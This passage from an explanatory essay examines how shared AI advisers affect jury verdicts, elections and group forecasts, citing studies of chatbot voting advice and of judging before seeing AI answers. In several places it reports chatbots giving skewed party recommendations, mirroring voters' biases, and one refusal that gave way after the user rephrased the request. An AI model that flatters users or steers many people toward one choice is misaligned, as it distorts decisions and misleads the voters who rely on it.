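Now four of the jurors privately ask the same AI and vote as it suggests, while the other eight judge for themselves. If the AI is right, only three of the eight need to be right for a correct majority, which happens about 97% of the time. If the AI is wrong, seven of the eight must be right, and this happens only about 17% of the time. Let p be the AI's chance of being right. The jury does as well as before when

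0.97p + 0.17(1 − p) = 0.79,

which gives p of about 0.77.

An AI that was right 70% of the time would make each of the four jurors more accurate but lower the chance of a correct majority from 79% to about 73%. How accurate the AI must be to avoid lowering that chance depends on how many jurors follow it.

| Jurors who follow the AI | Correct majority when the AI is right | Correct majority when the AI is wrong | Accuracy the AI needs for the jury to break even |
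|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 67% | 65% |
| 2 | 91% | 51% | 70% |
| 4 | 97% | 17% | 77% |
| 6 | over 99% | 0% | 79% |

One juror with a slightly better source helps the jury. If six jurors follow the AI, the majority cannot be correct when the AI is wrong, so the AI must be about as accurate as the whole unaided jury to help.

Sharing one source makes the jury less accurate than it would be if the four jurors improved separately. If each of them were right 77% of the time for unrelated reasons, the jury would have a correct majority about 87% of the time. Because they all rely on one AI with the same accuracy, the figure stays at 79%.

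The example makes the unaided jury look more accurate than a real one, because jurors who hear the same witnesses already share some errors. So the AI could probably be less accurate than the table shows and still leave the jury as accurate as it would be without it. But the AI receives only what a juror types, and a juror who already suspects the defendant may leave out evidence in the defendant's favor.

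Jurors who describe the case differently to an AI may get different answers about guilt. They are more likely to get the same answer to a general question, such as how often examiners misread partial fingerprints, and a mistake in that answer could recur in other trials. Imagine 1,000 juries whose verdicts all depend on this question. Without AI, about 787 would have a correct majority on the first vote, seldom varying by more than about 25. If four members of each jury followed the same AI, and it was 77% likely to be right about the question, the expected number would be almost the same. But the actual number would be about 975 if the AI was right and about 170 if it was wrong. Appeal courts might not notice the pattern, since each jury would appear to have reached its verdict separately.

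### Asking alone and asking together

If the law allowed it, the jury could instead vote first and then consult the AI as a group. The best way to combine independent votes is to weight each one by the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. If each juror is right 65% of the time, an AI that is right 77% of the time would count for slightly less than two votes. A seven-to-five majority leads by two votes, so the AI should only break ties, not overturn a majority.

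Using the AI to break ties would raise the jury's accuracy to about 89%. If a coin toss broke the ties instead, the unaided jury would be right about 85% of the time, and the jury with four private followers about 83%. The jury with followers does worse because those four jurors cast the AI's vote instead of their own.

Consulting the AI together would be no safer if all twelve jurors then deferred to it, since the jury would be right only 77% of the time. Research suggests that groups resist advice more than individuals do. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2019), in *Why dyads heed advice less than individuals do*, had students estimate quantities such as the population of Hamburg, either alone or in pairs. The students then saw another person's or pair's estimates and could revise their own. Across the 15 questions in the first study, individuals gave the advice an average weight (w)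 of about 0.36, and pairs about 0.23.

Pairs have a good reason to give advice less weight than individuals do. If everyone is equally skilled and independent, an individual should give one adviser's opinion a weight of one half, a pair should give it one third, and twelve jurors should give it one thirteenth. But the pairs also gave advice less weight when they had little reason to. On three questions, the students shared a strong bias, which a second opinion from within the pair could hardly reduce. Pairs still gave the advice a weight of only 0.27, compared with 0.39 for individuals.

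To explain this, Schultze and colleagues propose that people know two opinions are better than one but fail to notice when both share an error. If they are right, private AI use is especially risky for a jury, because if four jurors asked the same chatbot and agreed, the others might give their agreement too much weight. The four would also have a reason to hide their source, because using it was illegal.

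The advisers in these experiments were people, and the answers were numbers, so pairs could compromise on a number in between. Twelve jurors choosing between guilty and not guilty might respond differently to an AI, particularly after days of deadlock. The results support recording independent votes before a group sees any advice, but they don't justify letting juries consult an AI, because the legal objection would remain.

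### What an assistant should do when a user seems to be a juror

An assistant should not discuss the case with a user who is serving on a jury or waiting for selection. The parties can't respond to what the assistant tells a juror, even if it offers arguments for both sides or a range of probabilities instead of one. The assistant should briefly explain that jurors must rely on the evidence and the judge's instructions, and suggest sending the judge a written question.

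The same applies to general questions that bear on the case. A student can ask an assistant what "reasonable doubt" means or how reliable fingerprints are, but a juror should get the law from the judge and the science from the witnesses. The assistant can still help a juror with practical matters, such as finding the court's address or asking an employer for time off.

If a juror has already received an answer about the case, the assistant should advise them to tell the court promptly and not to repeat the answer to other jurors. The Ninth Circuit instruction requires jurors to notify the court immediately if any of them is exposed to outside information. A juror who wants help with a complaint about another juror should write to the judge without the assistant's help, since describing the dispute to it could reveal the jury's deliberations, which is a crime in New South Wales.

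Radar Digital's *US judge bans AI in hearings and warns chatbots* reports that a federal judge in Illinois restricted AI use in court after a lawyer used a chatbot to answer the judge's questions. The judge also addressed AI agents directly, asking them to warn their users. A similar notice for jurors could help if an assistant read it, but an assistant answering a question a juror types on a phone may never see it.

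The assistant will often have to guess whether a user is a juror. Someone who writes "the judge told us not to look this up" probably is, while someone who asks about a famous trial probably isn't. If the signs are unclear, the assistant can reasonably ask one short question about whether the user is serving on the jury. Law students, novelists and former jurors can then get a full answer. So will a juror who lies or who asks only what a legal term means, and an assistant could prevent this only by refusing to explain the law to anyone.

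## Voters who ask an AI how to vote

Unlike jurors, who must not ask a chatbot about their case, voters may ask anyone about anything. One evening in September 2026, Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going through the midterm ballot with ChatGPT. Whether it matters that many other voters do the same depends on what a vote is for.

On one view, voters estimate a fact. If nearly everyone in a town wants less traffic, a vote on a toll road is a judgment about whether the road will reduce it. Condorcet's theorem applies, and an adviser's errors can make the majority wrong. On another view, a vote expresses the voter's interests and values. When a tenant wants lower rents and a landlord wants higher ones, there is no correct rent for their votes to average towards. A shared adviser does harm here if it leads people to cast votes that don't represent them.

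Most real votes mix the two. Even a voter who cares only about values has to know which party shares them, and a chatbot can get that wrong. When voters misjudge the parties independently of one another, a small party loses some of its natural supporters but also gains some from other parties. If a popular chatbot never names that party, the party loses supporters without gaining others in return.

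### How many voters ask

The figures for the 2026 midterms only indirectly measure how many voters ask an AI how to vote. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), which tells Johnson's story, cites the Pew Research Center's finding that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them. So roughly a fifth of adults search for information with chatbots, and presumably fewer ask about their ballots.

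Dutch figures don't directly measure how many voters ask an AI how to vote either. Before the October 2025 election, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), a press release from the Dutch data protection authority, reported that more and more voters were using chatbots to choose a party, but it gave no number. The authority's later report, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), reports that 5% of Dutch people, and 11% of those aged 18 to 34, use chatbots for news. Some of these people will never ask a chatbot how to vote, and some people who don't use chatbots for news may ask.

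### The Dutch test

Shortly before that election, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens tested what answers voters would get if they asked an AI how to vote. Its press release gives the results, and its 2026 report summarises the method.

The authority built profiles of fictitious voters using statements from Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two websites that ask voters about political statements and show which parties share their views. Each profile matched the positions of one party. The authority gave the profiles to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat, asked each chatbot for the three most suitable parties, and compared the answers with the party whose positions the profile matched. News reports differ on the number of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025), in *Fact check*, give 200 for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog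 warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in total.

The chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. Four parties (D66, SP, VVD and PvdD) came first much less often. Another four (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never did, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

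If the authority used the same number of profiles for each of 15 parties, a perfect adviser would have put either the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first about 13% of the time. The authority calls the pattern a "vacuum cleaner effect" because the PVV drew most of the conservative profiles and GroenLinks-PvdA most of the progressive ones.

The two favoured parties were also forecast to win the most seats, so the chatbots may simply have named the best-known party on the voter's side. But that can't explain why they also recommended JA21, a young party with much less press coverage, surprisingly often.

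The chatbots in this test are now more than a year old, and the political views of its fictitious voters were unusually easy to identify. A real voter has a mixture of opinions and may type only two or three of them, which gives an assistant less information.

Such advice could shift one or two of the 150 seats in the Dutch lower house, which could matter where coalitions depend on a few seats. Suppose a party has the support of 6% of voters, worth nine seats, and a tenth of its supporters follow the advice of a chatbot that never names it. The party drops to 5.4% and loses about one seat. If instead a tenth of the whole electorate follows the chatbot, and on its advice 30% of them vote for a party that only 20% of them would otherwise have chosen, that party gains one percentage point, or one or two seats.

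### Better matches, but a skewed total

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) studied real German voters and found that flawed advice might still improve on what people do without it, which the Dutch test could not show. The 6,022 participants had voted in the 2025 federal election, given their positions on taxes and spending, immigration, and climate change, and rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. Gemini 3 Flash received only these answers and recommended a party for each person.

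The researchers scored each match by multiplying the gap between voter and party on each issue by the issue's importance to the voter, then adding up the results. They took the parties' positions from expert ratings. By this measure, Gemini recommended a better match than their chosen party to just over half of the voters, the same party to just over a third, and a worse match to about 12%. The average gain was equivalent to a party being about 1.5 points closer, on an 11-point scale, on an issue of the highest importance.

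Yet Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the voters. A simple calculation from the same answers and the expert ratings would have recommended it to about 20%, and about 15% had voted for it. So although the advice brought most voters closer to a party that shared their views, it left the AfD's total further from that 20% than their own votes had. As with the 25 analysts, an adviser can help most of the people who consult it and still distort their combined result.

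The individual gain is probably smaller than it looks, because the score counts any vote cast for another reason, such as distrust of a party's leader or concern about pensions, as a poor match. Comparing Gemini with the expert calculation is fairer because both used the same three issues. They disagreed on which party fit best for 32% of the voters, mostly between parties on the voter's side of politics.

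Chatbots can favour centrist parties as well as those at the extremes. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes an audit in which several models advised fictitious Danish voters. The models recommended three parties disproportionately often, one of them the centrist Moderates. Some models never ranked the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats first. Nobody could have predicted the Danish favourites from the Dutch ones, so an election authority would have to test chatbots on its own country's parties.

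### A preference for existing policies

Referendums fit the factual view better than elections do, because voters judge a proposal instead of choosing a representative. In a referendum, an AI adviser should give consistent answers to equivalent questions, and it is easier to test whether its answers are consistent than whether they are right.

Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026) did this with policy dilemmas related to climate change. The news site ScholarPeer (not the AI reviewing system of the same name) reports their results in *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). In one example, a political staffer asks a chatbot about a plan to stop wind turbines while birds migrate, which would reduce the turbines' climate benefit by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. If the pause is already in force and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

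The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots favoured going ahead about 34% of the time when the plan was new and about 70% when it already existed.

Doubling the rate of approval for the same trade-off seems hard to justify, even though some caution about change is reasonable because switching has costs and an existing policy may have survived earlier scrutiny. Only 6.2% of the variation in the answers depended on which chatbot gave them, so voters who consulted different companies' assistants might still lean the same way. People also tend to prefer what already exists, and an assistant with the same preference would reinforce this shared bias instead of correcting it.

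The experiment did not involve voters, and the chatbots' advice on recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the bias. The form of the question also matters in party politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) gave nine models the official booklets that Swiss voters receive before a referendum. The models leaned left on abstract questionnaires but took centrist positions on the concrete proposals, so a general test of political bias may poorly predict the advice a model gives on a particular ballot.

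### One sixth of the electorate

Suppose a very large electorate chooses between two policies, and each voter, judging alone, has a 60% chance of picking the one that will work. A share f of the voters follow an AI that is wrong. The share of correct votes is then

0.6 × (1 − f),

which falls below one half when f exceeds 1 − 0.5/0.6, or one sixth. The opinion-leader model has the same threshold, for the same reason. The closer the contest would have been without the AI, the fewer followers it takes.

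| Voters who would be right without the AI | Share following a wrong AI that makes the majority wrong |
|---|---|
| 51% | 2% |
| 55% | 9% |
| 60% | 17% |
| 70% | 29% |

If one voter in ten followed the same wrong advice, the result would be reversed only if fewer than about 56% of voters would otherwise have been right.

The calculation assumes that the other voters judge independently, that all the followers get the same wrong answer from the AI and vote for it, and that without the AI the followers would have been right as often as the other voters. If the followers are less informed and would have been right only half the time, the AI changes fewer votes from right to wrong, and the threshold rises from one sixth to one fifth.

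Many people who ask an AI how to vote will not follow its advice. If wrong advice changes the votes of only one in four askers who would have voted correctly, two thirds of the electorate would have to ask before the majority turned wrong. How easily chatbots change minds therefore matters as much as how many people use them. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* summarises an Australian study in which conversations with ChatGPT had small and inconsistent effects on climate sceptics' views, and these effects tended to shrink over time.

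But fading matters less if people consult the chatbot while they fill in the ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) describes a Baltimore voter, Rikki Powers, who asked Claude to summarise the candidates, checked some of the links and voted on the spot. Powers was also looking for advice, and so may have been readier to take it than a sceptic whom a researcher asks to debate a chatbot.

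Opposing influences raise the threshold. If a share g of the voters follow a newspaper that is right, the majority is wrong only when

f > 1/6 + (2/3)g.

If 10% of voters follow the newspaper (g = 10%), the AI needs more than 23% of voters to follow it, instead of 17%, to overturn the correct majority. The newspaper's readers only partly offset an equal number of the AI's followers, because most of those readers would have voted correctly anyway. But if the AI and the newspaper have equally many followers, the majority stays correct as long as some voters still judge for themselves. Other influences may favour the same option as the AI, and their followers then count towards the one-sixth threshold.

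Real voters already share newspapers, parties and friends, so an unaided electorate will sometimes be wrong too. If only 45% of voters would have chosen the better policy, an AI that is right can correct the majority if just over 9% of all voters follow its advice. A fairly small group of followers can therefore decide the outcome in either direction, so the AI's accuracy on that particular question matters a great deal. This is not an argument for keeping AI away from voters in general.

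### Four ways to answer

An assistant can refuse to help, explain the parties' positions, ask about the voter's priorities before discussing any party, or name a party to vote for. Developers mostly discourage their models from naming one.

The Dutch authority wants chatbots to refuse requests for voting advice. Joost van der Burgt, who managed its project, compared these requests to questions about improvised weapons, which chatbots already decline. A refusal adds no shared error to the vote. The Reuters Institute's *How AI chatbots responded to basic questions about the 2024 European elections* found that Gemini usually replied that it was still learning how to answer and directed people to Google Search.

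Refusals seldom last. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles Democrat, photographed a ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined, but it advised a vote for the incumbent mayor after Taylor asked for progressive groups' recommendations and a strategy for keeping a Republican out of the top two. Refusals like this mainly stop people who don't know how to rephrase the question. The Dutch authority also found that safeguards against voting advice often failed.

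The stronger objection is that refusal leaves voters less informed. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, asks what the alternative is, since few people will spend hours researching candidates at the county clerk's office. One Californian facing 61 candidates for governor turned to Claude. In the German study, policy match improved 43% more for the least politically interested voters than for the most interested. Atkinson and Saproza note that conventional voting websites mostly reach young, educated people who already follow politics, so referring everyone else to such a site may not help them much.

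The objection is weaker in the Netherlands, where an assistant can decline and refer voters to StemWijzer, than in an American school board election with no comparable website and little news coverage. A voting website is also a shared adviser, so a flaw in its method would mislead many people at once. But its method is public, so parties and journalists can find the flaw and complain about it before election day.

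Explaining positions answers much of the objection and still leaves the choice to the voter. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe Wahl.Chat, a German chatbot that relies on party manifestos and tells users when a party has not addressed an issue. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told them that people without a university education were especially likely to feel better informed after using a chatbot of this kind. But that feeling is weak evidence that they learned much, and Rafael Batista of Johns Hopkins University warned in NPR's report that people may become more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world".

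Explanations can also spread the same error to many voters. If an assistant misstates a party's pension policy, it will probably do so for everyone who asks. Velez thinks current tools favour candidates who are prominent in the local press and on social media. Some campaigns have responded by publishing material in formats that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points, much as researchers might rewrite a paper to suit an AI reviewer.

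Asking about priorities first lets people with different values get different answers, which matters most if votes are meant to represent them. ChatGPT did something similar in West Virginia when it declined to tell Johnson how to vote but offered to compare the candidates on criteria that Johnson chose. But good questions don't guarantee a good match. The Dutch chatbots received detailed profiles and still matched most of them with one of two parties.

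Questions about priorities can also lead an AI to flatter the voter. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion at Cornell University, observed that AI tends to mirror users' biases and to describe candidates from the voter's own point of view. A representative vote requires the AI to reflect the voter's values, but if it also reflects the voter's mistaken beliefs about what a policy would do, it makes the vote worse on either view.

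Naming a party is the most useful answer for a hurried voter, but it is also the answer most likely to lead many voters into the same error, because all the assistant's mistakes feed into a single choice that they can copy. Asking for more names doesn't necessarily help. The Dutch authority asked for three, and some parties still hardly appeared.

In an election between parties or candidates, the assistant should probably ask about the voter's priorities, then explain where every plausible candidate stands on them, with links to the evidence. With 61 candidates, the assistant has to shorten the list, but it can state the rule it used and let the voter change it. In a referendum on a factual question, priorities matter less, so the assistant should give the evidence for both outcomes and check that its answer doesn't depend on which policy is already in force.

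## Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer

A developer can choose when an assistant gives its answer as well as what the answer contains. If every member of a group writes down a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, the AI cannot have influenced those judgments. This is called judging first, and a group can use the first judgments in two ways.

Members can revise their first judgments after seeing the AI's answer, and the group then combines the revised judgments. The AI still influences the group through every member, though probably less than if they hadn't recorded a judgment first. Alternatively, the organiser (whoever collects the answers) can keep the first judgments unchanged and add the AI's answer once, at the end. Researchers have mostly tested revision, and mostly on individuals.

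### Judging first and then revising

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then replace it with something similar in flavour but lower in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In some conditions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. Other conditions used one of three designs meant to make people think before taking advice: participants had to answer first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it.

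The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that made people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions. They didn't raise accuracy overall, because people also followed correct suggestions a little less. These figures pool all three designs. The researchers found no significant differences between the designs, so the results provide no evidence that judging first works better than a 30-second wait.

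The study measured only individuals, but its figures suggest how a large group would have done if it had chosen the ingredient by vote, with the most popular answer winning. When the AI was wrong, even among people who had to think first, about 48% would have voted for its suggestion and about 27% for the right answer, so the group would usually have been wrong. Without the AI, the right answer would have received about 49% of the votes and probably won. A design can therefore keep many individuals from adopting the AI's mistakes and still leave the group with the wrong answer.

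In one study, experts rarely changed the judgments they had made before seeing the AI's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's assessment together with the X-ray. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis first, then saw the AI's assessment and could change their answers. These eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Where they disagreed with the AI, they did so only about 5% of the time.

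The order made little difference to accuracy, which was 91% for the radiologists who saw the AI's assessment at once and 90% for those who judged first. On findings that radiologists seldom dispute, those who judged first did better when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) and worse when it was right (94% against 96%). Both groups averaged just over three minutes per image, so judging first took no extra time.

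Fogliato and colleagues also measured how much the radiologists agreed with one another, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.55 among those who saw the AI's assessment immediately and 0.49 among those who made their own judgment first. Since the two groups were almost equally accurate, the lower figure suggests that those who judged first shared fewer errors. But the researchers never combined the diagnoses into a group judgment, and such a small difference between groups of eleven and eight people could easily be due to chance. The researchers also counted a finding as present if at least half of an earlier panel of radiologists had reported it, so an error that most radiologists make would have counted as correct.

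Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with non-experts that also found little or no effect. Green and Chen found that accuracy improved only marginally when participants made a prediction before seeing the AI's. An earlier study by Fogliato and others detected no difference.

In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues had teams of four students solve 19 logic puzzles with help from a simulated chatbot that was right on 13 of them. Every student first answered alone. Some teams then saw the chatbot's answer and discussed the puzzle for two minutes. The others discussed it for one minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the chatbot's answer and had another minute to reconsider.

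Teams that saw the chatbot's answer before talking were right 79% of the time, compared with 75% for teams that talked first. But the teams that talked first had started lower. When the researchers combined members' private answers, weighted by confidence, these teams scored 50% and the others 58%. The teams that talked first therefore gained slightly more, 25 percentage points compared with 21.

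The experiment is too small to show which order is better. The paper reports six teams, although its statistics imply seven, and a difference of four points could easily be due to chance. The teams that talked first also had half as long to consider the chatbot's answer. Because every student judged first, the experiment can't compare these teams with teams that didn't. Both kinds of team did better than students who worked alone with the chatbot, which may be the more interesting result. Those students were right 69% of the time, about as often as the chatbot itself.

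### Hiding the crowd's forecast

Forecasting websites faced a similar problem before AI assistants existed, because a visible crowd forecast can influence everyone who sees it, as a shared adviser can. On Metaculus, the "community prediction" is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to Metaculus's help pages in autumn 2025, the site hides this figure from everyone for a while after a question opens so that the first forecasts don't bias later ones. Users can also choose to hide it permanently.

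Many tournament questions have a substantial "hidden period" at the start. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives a different reason for this: the crowd is more accurate than most forecasters, so people could earn decent scores just by copying it. Metaculus also scores forecasters on "coverage", which is normally the share of a question's lifetime for which they have a forecast in place. To encourage forecasts during the hidden period, it can make that period count for half or even all of the coverage. Some scores depend only on the forecast that stands when the crowd's figure appears. This gives people a reason to take their first judgment seriously, which they might not do if they expected to revise it anyway.

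Once the community prediction appears, forecasters may revise their forecasts, and the community prediction changes accordingly. The Swiss students who estimated the number of murders also made their first estimates before seeing anyone else's, but their later estimates still converged. A hidden period therefore protects the first forecasts, but the final median will benefit only if people don't move too far towards the crowd afterwards.

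Hiding the crowd's figure also doesn't stop forecasters from consulting the same AI. Metaculus allows human competitors to use AI tools as long as their final forecasts reflect their own decisions and understanding. Their forecasts may share a model's errors even before they see the community prediction. Metaculus leaves registered bots out of its combined forecasts by default, but this doesn't remove the influence of a model that people consulted privately. A website could ask forecasters to enter a number before they consult an AI, though it would have to rely on their honesty. It could also ask which model they used and later check whether users of the same model made the same mistakes.

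### What judging first does to an average

In the earlier example, the 25 analysts' own forecasts each have an error variance of 100, and their AI adviser has an error variance of 25. Here, judging first is assumed to lower the weight they give the advice from 0.8 to 0.3. The table compares this with the other ways of using their forecasts.

| Procedure | Group error, no shared bias | Group error, shared bias of 6 |
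|---|---|---|
| Analysts see the AI's figure first (w = 0.8) | 16.16 | 17.6 |
| Analysts judge first, then revise (w = 0.3) | 4.21 | 21.85 |
| Manager averages the first judgments and ignores the AI | 4 | 40 |
| Manager averages the first judgments and adds the AI's figure at the best weight | 3.45 | 15.4 |

If the analysts share no bias of their own, judging first and then revising removes nearly all the harm from the shared adviser, though the group would do slightly better by ignoring the AI. If they share an optimistic bias of 6 units, judging first makes the group less accurate, because the analysts hold on to an error that the AI could have corrected. With these numbers, lowering the weight they give the AI's answer from 0.8 to 0.3 helps the group only if their shared bias is below about 5.2 units.

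A weight of 0.3 after judging first is realistic. Individuals in the experiments by Schultze and colleagues, who also estimated before seeing advice, gave it an average weight of about 0.36. The starting weight of 0.8 is less certain. It would make an analyst's own forecast most accurate, but people may give advice less weight than that even when they see it first. Among the radiologists, the order made a modest difference. When the AI flagged a finding, those who saw the flag at once reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. Asking people to judge first may therefore change a group's accuracy less than the table suggests, whether it helps or hurts.

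Revision also involves a trade-off between the group's accuracy and that of its members. With no shared bias, an analyst's own squared error is 20 at a weight of 0.8 and about 51 at a weight of 0.3. An analyst who has to act on their own forecast alone could reasonably object to a procedure that encouraged the lower weight.

Keeping the first judgments avoids this conflict. Each analyst sends the manager a forecast, then consults the AI and gives its figure as much weight as they like in their own work. The manager uses only these first forecasts and adds the AI's figure once. The analysts can then have an error of 20 in their own decisions while the group has an error of 3.45. A manager who also collects the revised forecasts can apply the before-and-after correction for AI-assisted crowds, which requires both averages.

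### Choosing the AI's weight

To reach 3.45 or 15.4, the manager has to know how much weight to give the AI. The best weight is (H − C) / (H + A − 2C), the same formula as for a crowd and an AI forecaster. H is the squared error of the group's average, A is the squared error of the AI's figure, and C is the expected product of their errors, but all three now include any bias. With no shared bias, the weight is 0.14, as before. If the group's members share a bias of 6 that the AI lacks, H rises from 4 to 40 and the weight rises to 40/(40 + 25), or about 0.62.

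A weight w that differs from the best weight w* adds

(w − w*)² × (H + A − 2C)

to the group's squared error. Missing by 0.1 adds only 0.29 with no shared bias and 0.65 with a bias of 6, so small mistakes hardly matter. Misjudging the bias is much more expensive. A manager who wrongly assumes a bias of 6 and uses 0.62 gets an error of about 10, when ignoring the AI would have given 4. One who overlooks a real bias of 6 and uses 0.14 gets about 30, twice the best possible.

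The manager can't detect a shared bias from the forecasts alone, because a bias that raises all 25 analysts' forecasts by 6 units doesn't change how much they differ from one another. A persistent gap between the group's average and the AI's figure suggests that one of them is biased, but the manager needs past results to tell which. If the analysts have no bias, their average typically misses by about 2 units, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. An average that was too high by about 6 in each of the last five years would be hard to explain by chance.

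Measuring the AI's accuracy requires more past forecasts. If its errors follow a bell curve, an estimate of its squared error based on 20 forecasts will typically be off by about 30%. That would add less than 0.1 to the group's error if there is no shared bias, and less than 0.5 if the shared bias is 6, so a rough estimate is good enough.

The manager also needs to know whether the AI is biased in the same direction as the analysts. Suppose both are 6 units too high. Then H is 40, A is 61 and C is 36, and the best weight falls back to 0.14. The group's error is about 39.4, hardly better than the 40 it would have without the AI, because no weight can remove a bias they share.

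These records are useful only if the analysts made their past forecasts without AI advice and the AI's past forecasts came from a similar model on similar questions. A company that lets everybody consult an assistant before forecasting will gradually lose the ability to measure how accurate its people are without it. Developers also replace their models often, so an AI's record can be out of date by the time it is long enough to use. Without a record, the manager could split the weight evenly. The error would then be 7.25 with no shared bias and about 16.3 with a bias of 6. In both cases the best weight would give a smaller error, but an even split avoids the largest errors.

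### The hybrid confirmation tree

A hybrid confirmation tree combines separate judgments on a yes-or-no decision without estimating a weight. A human and an AI first judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second human judges the case without seeing the AI's advice, and that person's answer is final. The result is always the same as a majority vote of the two humans and the AI, but the second human is needed only when the first two judgments differ.

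*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice, where one person sees the AI's answer and makes the final decision. The study used ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths seen during colonoscopies, and recognising deepfake videos and fake hotel reviews. For every case, the researchers took all possible pairs of people who had judged it without advice and worked out the decision the tree would have produced for each pair.

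The tree was more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points, with a 95% interval from 3.73 to 5.27. Three of the datasets allow a direct comparison with revision, because people judged a case, saw the AI's answer and could then immediately revise. Keeping the first judgments and using the tree was better than letting people revise by 5.8 points for predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested, 4.6 points for deepfakes and 4.7 points for skin lesions. The skin-lesion result is uncertain because that dataset was small.

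The gain comes from how each procedure settles disagreements. An unaided person and the AI gave different answers in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people who received its advice switched to its answer 34% of the time, while the second human in the tree agreed with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who received its advice kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second human chose the correct answer 47% of the time.

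The table applies these rates to 100 typical cases.

| Disagreements per 100 cases | Correct decisions with AI advice | Correct decisions with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| 21 in which the AI is right | 7 | 15 |
| 13 in which the AI is wrong | 10 | 6 |

The tree gains about 8 correct decisions and loses about 4. These rounded rates give a net gain of roughly 3.5 points, a little less than the 4.45 that Berger and colleagues estimated directly. People who received advice changed their minds in only about 29% of disagreements, which is close to the weight of 0.3 in the analysts example. They mostly defended their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. The second human in the tree has no earlier answer to defend, but isn't better at spotting the AI's mistakes. The tree works only because the AI was right in most of its disagreements with people.

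### What the tree costs

The AI was right in 77% of cases. When it was wrong, the tree was 11.9 points less accurate than AI advice and 17.2 points less accurate than people on their own. When it was right, the tree was 10.4 points more accurate than AI advice. If those gaps stayed the same, the tree would lose its advantage over AI advice once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. In the dataset on news headlines, where the AI was right only 52% of the time, the tree's lead was 3 points, with an interval from about −4 to 10, which fits this estimate.

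A hospital that adopts the tree may make fewer mistakes, but more of the remaining ones will be the AI's, and other hospitals that use the same AI may repeat them, as can happen with journals that share an AI reviewer. In roughly one case in ten, the first human made the same mistake as the AI. The tree then accepts the wrong answer and nobody else reviews the case, so an organisation should have a second person check a sample of the cases in which the human and the AI agree.

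Using a second person also adds work. Berger and colleagues report that the tree needed one in 22% to 49% of cases, although their supplementary figures give a lowest rate of 20%. Because they compared the tree with a single advised person, some of its advantage may come from the extra human. In an earlier paper, they tested the tree against a majority vote of three unaided people in six datasets, four of them on tasks that the later study also covers. The tree was up to 10 points more accurate and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments.

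The tree's benefit depends heavily on who the second human is. Berger and colleagues sorted people into low, middle and high performers in the datasets where the same people judged with and without advice. For low performers, a tree in which a high performer settled disagreements with the AI was 17 points better than getting AI advice. When another low performer settled them, the tree was about one point worse. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors judge first and call a senior doctor only when they disagree with the AI.

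The tree was usually more accurate than advice in which the AI explained its answer or gave other help. Across 16 tests of such advice, the tree was clearly better in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three tests where it did worse all used fake hotel reviews, which people could recognise only 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. A second human who is practically guessing can't settle a disagreement, and people would have done better to accept the AI's answer more often.

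These results come from people who judged alone and didn't know that their answers would go into a tree. In practice, the second human will know that a colleague and the AI disagreed, and may try to guess who said what. The first human might also privately consult a similar AI, whose answer would tend to match the official AI's. The tree would then count one opinion twice and skip the second human. An organisation should therefore record the first judgment before the AI's answer is available and hide both answers from the second human.

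Humans and AI can make correlated errors even if everybody judges separately. In their earlier paper, Berger and colleagues varied this correlation in a model and found that when people and the AI make nearly identical decisions, the tree can't be more accurate than both the AI alone and a human majority. The tree does best when people and the AI are about equally accurate and make different mistakes.

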